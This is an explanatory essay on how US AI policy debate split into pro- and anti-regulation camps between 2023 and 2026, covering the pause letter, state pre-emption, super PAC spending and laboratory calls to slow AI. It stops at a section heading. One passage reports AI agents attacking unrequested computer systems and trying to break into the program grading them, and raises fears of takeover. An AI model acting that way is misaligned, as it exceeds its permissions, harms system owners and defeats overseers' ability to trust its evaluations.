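# The polarisation of AI policy debate over regulation, and what it does to public discussion of AI risk

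## What the two camps are and what polarisation means

The polarisation of AI policy debate is the split in public argument about artificial intelligence between two camps, one that favours new binding rules on the companies that develop AI and one that opposes most such rules. The split took shape after 2023, and most of the evidence about it is American. The "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation" camps are loose groupings of politicians, companies, campaigners and researchers, with no formal membership and many internal disagreements. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

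By late 2026 the camps in Washington had come to roughly match the two parties, though each party also contains people who side with the other camp. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as largely stalled. Republicans had taken their lead from President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, while Democratic leaders wanted a bill and were due to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

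### What each camp wants

The pro-regulation camp wants the law to require precautions that are now voluntary for developers. Its strongest reason is that some of the possible harms are severe and irreversible. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of disaster depend on what developers do. Whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends, he argues, on what safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This supports legislation because taking care takes time and money, so a careful company can lose ground to a careless one unless a rule binds both.

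Economists have formalised the argument from irreversibility. Suppose that releasing a technology might do permanent damage, and that a year of study would show whether it does. Waiting keeps open a choice that releasing it now would close off for good, and this has value even to someone with no particular dislike of risk. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, traces this reasoning to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, then sets against it a point that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made in 1994, that waiting also means going without a technology's benefits. If a model would speed up the search for new drugs, for example, delaying the model by a year would delay those drugs too. Rinehart, a sceptic about AI regulation, would press ahead. He would even accept large existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of something as permanent) if advanced AI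 reduced mortality. Whether it is better to wait depends on how bad the harm might be, how much people would learn from a delay and what benefits they would lose.

That loss from delay is central to the anti-regulation case. In the 2026 midterm elections the camp worked mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The network's backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups active in AI politics, Gage (2026) says the network believes that AI means abundance, that regulation entrenches the incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should pre-empt the states, stopping them from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

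The China argument is that AI is a race between nations, so any rule that slows American developers helps a rival. After New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on data centres in 2026, a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to "weaken America's competitive edge over China in the AI race", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Fear of China is not confined to one camp, though. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) compares the call to slow down and control AI with the call to beat China to it. The two conflict, but many of the big players want to believe both.

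Another concern is regulatory capture, in which firms get rules shaped to serve themselves, for example by keeping competitors out. Licensing or testing requirements that are a minor burden for a giant company can put a start-up out of business. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm warned the UK Parliament against letting large AI companies use speculative claims about risk to set up "a government-protected cartel" (quoted in Mehlman and Perault, 2024, *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*). Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, makes the accusation against Anthropic, arguing that unless its revenue keeps accelerating, it needs the industry to remain an oligopoly. The suspicion is fair, but it concerns motive. A rule that benefits Anthropic may still prevent harm, and having no rules may still be good policy even though it benefits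 a firm that invests in AI start-ups.

### Why two camps are too few

Several people who tried to map the debate counted three sides. One group fears catastrophe, including human extinction. Another concentrates on harms already under way, such as biased policing and hiring software, or on the power of large technology companies. The third, industry optimists, expects enormous benefits and worries mainly that regulation will delay them. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called these groups safetyists, sceptics and accelerationists in its 2025 discussion *AI Triad*. According to the centre's course *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the sceptics also doubt that AI will transform very much. In 2023, AI ethics researchers, who worried about present harms, quarrelled with AI safety researchers, who worried about catastrophe, though both wanted AI companies under tighter control.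 Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call this quarrel an "apparent conflict".

Writers who divide the debate into three camps define those camps differently. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition. Their warriors include company heads who ask for regulation and investors who fight it.

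Dividing the debate into three camps explains why alliances change with the question. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, calls the camps doomers, realists and boosters. In its account, doomers and realists agree, against boosters, that too little regulation is a greater danger than too much. Realists and boosters agree that extinction does not deserve attention now. Boosters and doomers agree that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, might arrive within a few years, which realists doubt. In a public debate that year on whether AI poses an existential threat, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell both argued that it does not, but for different reasons. LeCun saw technical problems that engineers would solve, and Mitchell doubted that AI could become so powerful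 in the near term. Readers of the post objected that real people do not fit so neatly into these groups. Yoshua Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power, and the heads of the largest AI laboratories voice fears of catastrophe while building the technology.

So a person's view on regulation is a poor guide to their view of what AI can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar observation with a two-axis chart. One axis is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the slowness of institutions and organisations. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics fall in the same quadrant. Both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the institutional obstacles, but they disagree about whether to hurry towards it.

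People who fear catastrophe also disagree about legislation. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates those content with voluntary commitments by companies from those who want legally binding standards like the ones for medicines. It puts Amodei in the voluntary group, but that is out of date because he has since published principles for legislation.

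Mehlman and Perault divide the debate by faith in regulation. "Regulation optimists" think government can devise rules to contain unprecedented risks, and many of them are also enthusiastic about AI. "Regulation sceptics" think new rules will smother innovation and protect established companies. The camps don't follow party lines. The Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune, who could not agree on competition rules for app stores, introduced a bill on AI accountability together, while Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both resisted the idea of a new federal AI agency. The account is useful, but Perault runs AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the "sceptic" label is too broad. The article applies it to the Open Markets Institute, a leading voice for tougher antitrust law, because the institute shares the venture capitalists'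 worry about regulatory capture. The institute is hardly sceptical of regulation in general, since it distrusts licences for AI developers but wants regulators to rein in monopolies.

Both parties are split over AI. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, divides politicians and donors in both parties into friends and opponents of AI, with Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley on one side and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman and Vice President JD Vance on the other. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps among conservatives, including religious and populist sceptics who fear for workers, families and local communities. Gage counts six factions in all and complains that the usual division of political money into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" hides them. Supporting AI is also different from opposing its regulation. Saunders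 lists the New York assembly member Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats, but Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reports that Leading the Future, which sought candidates who supported AI and opposed regulation, made Bores its first official target.

### Three things people call polarisation

Political scientists use "polarisation" for several developments that need not occur together. Issue polarisation means that opinions on a question move towards opposite extremes. Partisan sorting means that opinions increasingly line up with party membership, whether or not anyone's views become more extreme. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side, rather than disagreement with their views. Some scholars treat sorting and issue polarisation as the same thing, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Partisanship and American Political Divide*.

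To see why it helps to distinguish them, we can imagine asking 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans whether the law should require safety tests before a company releases a frontier model.

| | Democrats (for / in the middle / against) | Republicans (for / in the middle / against) | All 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 60 / 80 / 60 |
| After sorting only | 50 / 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 60 / 80 / 60 |
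| After issue polarisation only | 45 / 10 / 45 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 90 / 20 / 90 |

At the start, a person's view is unrelated to their party. After sorting, a Democrat is five times as likely as a Republican to favour the tests. A headline about the gap between the parties would be accurate, but the country as a whole is no more divided than before, with 80 people still in the middle. Under issue polarisation alone, the middle nearly empties but the gap between the parties stays at zero. The political scientist Morris Fiorina uses similar tables of numbers in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* to argue that the American public has mostly sorted, whereas Congress has sorted and polarised. Sorting can happen when people change their views to fit their party, when they change party to fit their views, or when older voters die and more consistent younger ones replace them. Fiorina reports that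 on most issues people have been readier to change their views than their party.

Sorting does damage even where opinion stays moderate. Mason (2015) found that it had raised hostility between Americans of different parties more than it had pushed their positions apart. *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, a later study, used data from 1952 to 2020 to estimate how much two kinds of sorting had contributed to the growth in partisan dislike since 1980. The alignment of attitudes with party could account for 53 to 63 per cent of the growth, and the alignment of demographic groups with party for no more than 2.5 per cent.

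Leaders and voters may also differ in how polarised they are. Fiorina argues that politicians and activists sort first, and that the attentive part of the public follows less completely. In his example, abortion, delegates to the party conventions had begun to diverge before *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to divide in the same way. Over four decades of surveys, the average American continued to support legal abortion in about four of six listed circumstances. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, however, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) conclude that some ordinary partisans have polarised across whole programmes of issues, Republicans earlier than Democrats, while others have not.

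Saunders limits the claim of a fracture over AI to politicians, policy specialists and donors, and cautions that voters may not share it, since polls had ranked AI well below inflation or healthcare as a priority. Public attention to AI has risen since. In the November 2026 exit poll that Gage quotes, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But an issue can matter to voters without dividing them by party, and measuring the gap between parties requires surveys of what each party's supporters want.

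### Four kinds of claim in one sentence

Arguments about AI policy tend to combine several kinds of statement, as in "AI models can already help a novice make a biological weapon, within two years they will guide a novice through the whole process, and a law requiring tests before release would prevent attacks at an acceptable cost."

The statement that models can already help a novice is a capability claim, meaning a claim about what AI systems can do, and evidence can in principle settle it. Researchers could give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute for the real task. The part about two years also concerns capability, but it is a forecast, so until the date arrives people can only weigh the reasons behind it.

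The claim that a testing law would prevent attacks is a prediction about the law's effects, and it could be false even if everything in the sentence about the models were true. The tests might miss the dangerous ability, or an attacker might use a foreign model beyond the law's reach. Whether the added safety would justify the delay is a value judgement. Two people with identical estimates of the danger and the delay could still disagree about it, one thinking of patients who would wait longer for a treatment and the other of a small chance of mass death.

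A governance question, such as whether Congress should pass the testing law, draws on all of these at once, so a person who answers no might be rejecting any one of them. Slogans make it harder to tell which. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that their phrase "normal technology" is a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. The parts also can't always be separated. Amodei writes that a model's usefulness for building a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards, so the answer to "what can this model do?" already depends on what those developers chose to do or what a law required of them.

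## How regulation became the dividing line, 2023 to 2026

### The pause letter and the quarrel over reasons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted specialised regulators, audits, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time.

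No laboratory paused, but fear of an AI catastrophe, previously a minority concern, reached newspapers and legislatures within weeks. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The campaigners got the attention they wanted, and the companies also benefited because their leaders were now advising Congress on what to do about the technology as well as warning it of the dangers.

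Some of the angriest replies came from people who also wanted regulation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied before the end of the month. The four had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They supported some of its requests, including watermarking, and wanted laws to make companies open about their systems and accountable for them. In the quarrel that followed between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, each group suspected the other of drawing attention away from the risks it cared about.

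Others called this a false binary, since a government can act on both present and future harms. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), urged the two groups to judge particular risks separately from the politics of risk, and warned that a stand-off could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, to test whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. Participants who read about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned people more. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but weaker evidence about how legislators' time and research grants are divided, because an hour or a dollar spent on one problem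 is unavailable for the other.

### How three groups became two

Industry optimists offered a theory of their opponents' motives. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed an old account of Prohibition in which sincere "Baptists" wanted alcohol banned and "bootleggers" stood to profit from the ban. He argued that AI safety campaigners were the Baptists and that the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped licences would keep out competitors. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and that deaths it could have prevented were "a form of murder". He also listed the slogans of what he saw as a long campaign against technology, including both "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He therefore treated researchers who had spent the spring attacking each other as a single enemy.

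President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two weeks later, also grouped safety and ethics researchers together, but by responding to the concerns of both. For the safety researchers, it required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any existing model had used, to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. It also gave instructions on discrimination by algorithms, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI, which were concerns of the ethics researchers. Both groups' gains now depended on a Democratic president. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump that month, partly over technology policy.

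Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. Congress had never passed the reporting rule into law, so an executive order was enough to end it. The repeal freed frontier developers from a modest duty. The larger loss for the pro-regulation camp was that a technical requirement about training runs had become identified with one party.

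### Paris and the race with China

Governments first met over AI in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration about safety. The organisers of the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in France. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He added that when a big established company asks for safety rules, governments should check whom the rules would benefit. Around 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not, for different reasons. The British government objected to the text's vagueness about global governance and national security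 rather than to safety.

American companies that wanted fewer rules gained most from the change of subject. The argument about competition with China predated the summit: Andreessen had ended his June 2023 essay by calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all. It became more persuasive in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

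The race with China is a good argument against a particular rule only if China is close behind, the rule would delay American developers by more than their lead, and finishing first matters more than whatever the rule protects. A requirement to publish a safety plan would slow developers far less than a six-month halt to training, yet politicians have used the race to oppose both kinds of measure.

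The pro-regulation camp also invokes the race with China. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wants American developers to slow down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, describes Amodei's answer to the objection that this would help China. He argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress for three bills to that end, one of them on chip security. He also wants safety talks with Beijing. The White House speaks of winning the race, but it has agreed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei has praised it for doing so.

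### The fight over pre-emption

Congress had passed no AI regulation, but states had, and opponents of regulation turned to stopping them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill, with no federal rules to replace them. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states that kept regulating AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Developers stood to gain a decade almost free of AI-specific laws.

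Republican opposition mattered most in defeating the proposed ban on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders against it. Senator Josh Hawley opposed it as a gift to large technology companies. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it contained the ban and would have voted no. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, then abandoned the deal because she considered its protections too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

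That count overstates the opposition, because once Blackburn had withdrawn her support the ban was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The governors' letter is better evidence of a split, since they signed it while the ban could still have passed and their own president's allies were promoting it. These Republicans wanted to protect children, musicians, workers or the powers of their states, and few were worried about losing control of superhuman machines. Their opposition to the ban still put them on the same side as Anthropic, whose chief executive had attacked it in the *New York Times*.

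After a second attempt in Congress failed that autumn, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and again threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. But the order could still deter states worried about the cost of a lawsuit, and it gave the administration a threat it could use without a vote in Congress.

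The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published as a framework in March 2026. The White House asked for a national standard that would override burdensome state laws on AI development, and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. States would keep some powers, including the power to protect children. The framework offered more than the 2025 moratorium had, because it listed subjects for Congress to legislate on.

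Much of the remaining dispute is about which subjects the states should regulate and which should be left to the federal government. Amodei wants any federal law on frontier safety to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and says careless companies should still be open to lawsuits even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI but would accept federal pre-emption of state law on ordinary matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. The White House plan is close to the reverse, since it would let states regulate child safety but not frontier development. Mowshowitz and the White House both accept some pre-emption, so "for" or "against" doesn't describe either position well.

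### What the super PACs bought

The camps took the argument into the 2026 elections with a method borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. Leading the Future, the anti-regulation network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in money and pledges. Its lead committee's first filing showed that it had raised $50.3 million, according to NOTUS, and $50 million of that came from Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

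A rival network, Public First, followed months later. It consists of a non-profit parent, Public First Action, a lead committee and two super PACs, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. The parent had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other donors are mostly unknown, because a non-profit of this type need not name them. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donations on elections, although Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

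Both sides spent far less on candidates than they raised. The table's totals come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Public First figures predate the November vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent | $37.6m in 50 races | $23.3m in 14 races |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6m | $15.6m |
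| Supporting Republicans | $18.8m | $6.5m |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2m | none |
| Opposing Republicans | none | $0.8m |
| Largest race | $8.2m against Alex Bores | $13.2m for Alex Bores |

Leading the Future's lead committee had by then raised $75.1 million, about twice what the whole network spent on races. Some of the rest went to its own non-profit, Build American AI, which also keeps its donors private. Both networks supported candidates of both parties, which suggests that party membership does not settle a politician's view of AI. But Leading the Future spent money against only one candidate, a Democrat in Manhattan.

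Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models. His run in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district became the most expensive test of the two networks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the pro-regulation side's spending at $19 million, a figure that includes other groups as well as Public First. This money is hard to trace. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the super PAC that paid for Public First's share had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three-quarters of it directly from the non-profit.

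Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39 per cent of the vote and told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation in Congress. The result is little evidence of whether the advertising worked, since observers had expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him.

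The main purpose may have been to influence other politicians rather than to win the seat. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly sending those politicians a signal. The signal is that a legislator who writes AI rules without the industry's agreement will face well-funded opposition or, in Public First's version, receive well-funded support. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But OpenAI employees were among the donors to Public First's lead super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), while their company's president was funding the other side.

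After New York the industry became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. She also reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in the whole cycle, and that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

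Some accounts of the defeat claim more than the figures can support. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but that total combines crypto and AI. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) later attributed $170 million of the $250 million to crypto. She also explains why an industry's own success rate can mislead. The main crypto network claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, but it won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite and only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so a high win rate would not have shown that it persuaded anyone.

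The voters' anger was directed at data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races as Democrats took Congress, and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Someone can vote against a data centre because of its electricity use without having any opinion on whether developers should test models for biological risks. The election weakened politicians and donors close to the industry, but it gave much less guidance on what a frontier safety law should contain.

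### The laboratories ask for limits

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should start slowing down now.

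Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

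His plan had three steps. Laboratories would give outside evaluators employee-level access, as banks do with some supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law might forbid such a deal. The United States and its allies would then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

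Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He writes that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so using them to study alignment, the problem of making AI behave as intended, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research, but it leaves out the 2023 signatories' other aim, which was to give governments time to set up regulators and auditing. That work did not require dangerous models to examine, and most of it was still undone when Amodei asked for it three years later.

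Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the direction. On 29 September the laboratories signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. This gave the administration an agreement to point to and let the companies show good intentions without anyone accepting a legal duty.

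In November, Amodei published an outline of a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the laboratories. Laboratories would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and the government could block training or release. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of other laboratories spoke up within hours of him, on 30 November. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

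Brockman's signature is the hardest to explain if the debate has only two sides. He and his wife had given $25 million to a network that opposes stricter regulation, and fourteen months later he was asking for limits on superintelligence. These positions can be consistent, because a person may want the leading laboratories to agree on limits, or a single federal law to set them, and still want to stop 50 states from writing their own. If that is Brockman's position, "anti-regulation" describes his view of state legislation better than his view of AI's dangers.

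David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, answered that Amodei's plan was plain regulatory capture. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in 2025, after an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark. He was particularly concerned that the plan's fixed costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

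Both points depend on which developers a law covers. A law that covers only the largest developers removes most of the cost to small firms, but also the protection against small models. Sacks's objection is strong if the law covers everyone. Amodei's proposals are about frontier companies, so they are closer to the first kind, though such a law could still help Anthropic if it slowed a rival that was about to overtake it.

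People who want the companies regulated distrust them just as much. Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic draws others into the race by racing to the front to set a good example. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that politicians in Washington were losing patience with AI leaders and coming to see them as a liability.

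The division into two camps still fits the choice before Congress, where members will have to vote for or against a binding law and for or against overriding the states. It fits the people involved less well than it did in 2023. The chief executives whom Andreessen had called bootleggers now want more or less what he accused them of wanting, and the president of one of their companies helped pay for the campaign by Andreessen's side. Republicans who stopped the moratorium may vote with Anthropic on state powers while seeing it as one of the companies their states need protection from. Karpf would support a law but oppose giving its most prominent sponsor a part in running it. Opposition to a particular set of rules still unites the anti-regulation camp, while members of the pro-regulation camp still disagree about who should hold the power to slow AI down.

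## Theory and experiments on how a technical question becomes partisan

President Biden signed a reporting rule based on a count of computing operations, a technical measure that is neither left-wing nor right-wing. Nine months later, the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Some political scientists explain such changes by arguing that supporters copy their party's leaders. Others point to people's reluctance to hold opinions that their friends and neighbours would reject, or to specialists who lose an argument in private and take it to the public. All three can happen at once, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

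### Following the party

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which people may use instead of weighing the policy. The standard account of how these cues shape opinion is John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In Zaller's model, people who pay more attention to politics hear more political messages. People resist a message that conflicts with their leanings only if they recognise the conflict, often from the name of the party behind the message. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

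The chance that a message persuades someone is therefore the chance that they hear it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have heard it. Suppose Democratic leaders start arguing for compulsory safety tests on frontier models. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Attention to politics | Chance of hearing the argument | Democrats persuaded | Republicans persuaded | Gap |
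|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 90% | 90% × 90% = 81% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 72 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 50% × 40% = 20% | 25 points |
| Hardly any | 10% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 10% × 80% = 8% | 1 point |

Republicans who follow politics closely reject the argument because they recognise it as the other side's, while less attentive Republicans would accept it but seldom hear it. The gap between the parties' supporters therefore grows widest among people who follow politics closely. If leaders of both parties backed the tests, support for the tests would be highest among attentive people in both parties. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. The best-informed people supported the war most while leaders agreed about it, and divided most sharply once leaders disagreed.

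Zaller's model implies that the parties' supporters will differ little on AI while leaders send mixed signals, and that a gap will then open first among attentive voters. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats equally worried about AI. By May 2026 more Republicans than Democrats had warmed to it, and Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring his party. That would fit the model, but Axios also offered an explanation that doesn't involve signals from leaders, that younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs.

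### Protecting an identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, put more weight on what people risk by disagreeing with those around them. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but in some towns and workplaces a person can lose friends for holding the wrong one. Once an opinion has become a sign of belonging to a group, Kahan argued, people have good reason to accept evidence that supports their group's view and to look for flaws in evidence that does not. He called this identity-protective cognition. It can happen without a cue from a politician, and education may make it worse, since skilled reasoners are better at finding flaws.

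In 2009, Kahan and four colleagues published the best-known test on a new technology. They surveyed about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, which most participants knew little or nothing about. The researchers grouped participants by values instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority and want government to leave markets alone, while "egalitarian communitarians" dislike inequality and favour collective action. Some participants read nothing, and others read a balanced pair of paragraphs on possible benefits and risks. Among those who read nothing, about 61 per cent of each group thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the paragraphs, the researchers estimated that 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists and 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians did.

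This result suggests that even a fair summary of the evidence on AI could divide people as soon as they connected it with their feelings about business or government. For example, someone who distrusts regulators might reject a forecast of dangerous capabilities because accepting it would strengthen the case for a regulator.

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found this kind of reasoning in 2014 and named it solution aversion. Participants saw scientists' projections of global warming with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 55 per cent accepted the projected temperature rise when the remedy relied on the free market, but only 22 per cent did when it relied on government regulation. Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, so the true difference could be much smaller. The finding is relevant to AI because campaigners usually present the danger and the proposed law together.

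One reason for caution about Kahan's theory is that nanotechnology never became a party issue in the United States, although the experiment suggested that it easily could. Perhaps no prominent politician had a reason to fight about it. If so, a clash of values needs a party cue to become a lasting division.

The claim about skilled reasoners is also doubtful. Kahan and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who were good with numbers divided most over made-up data on gun control, but Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no such link in a large national sample a decade later. James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out in 2019 that even two people who both want the truth will reach different conclusions if they trust different experts. A trusted messenger could correct an honest mistake about whom to believe, but would have less effect on someone who wanted a particular answer.

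### From specialists to party conflict

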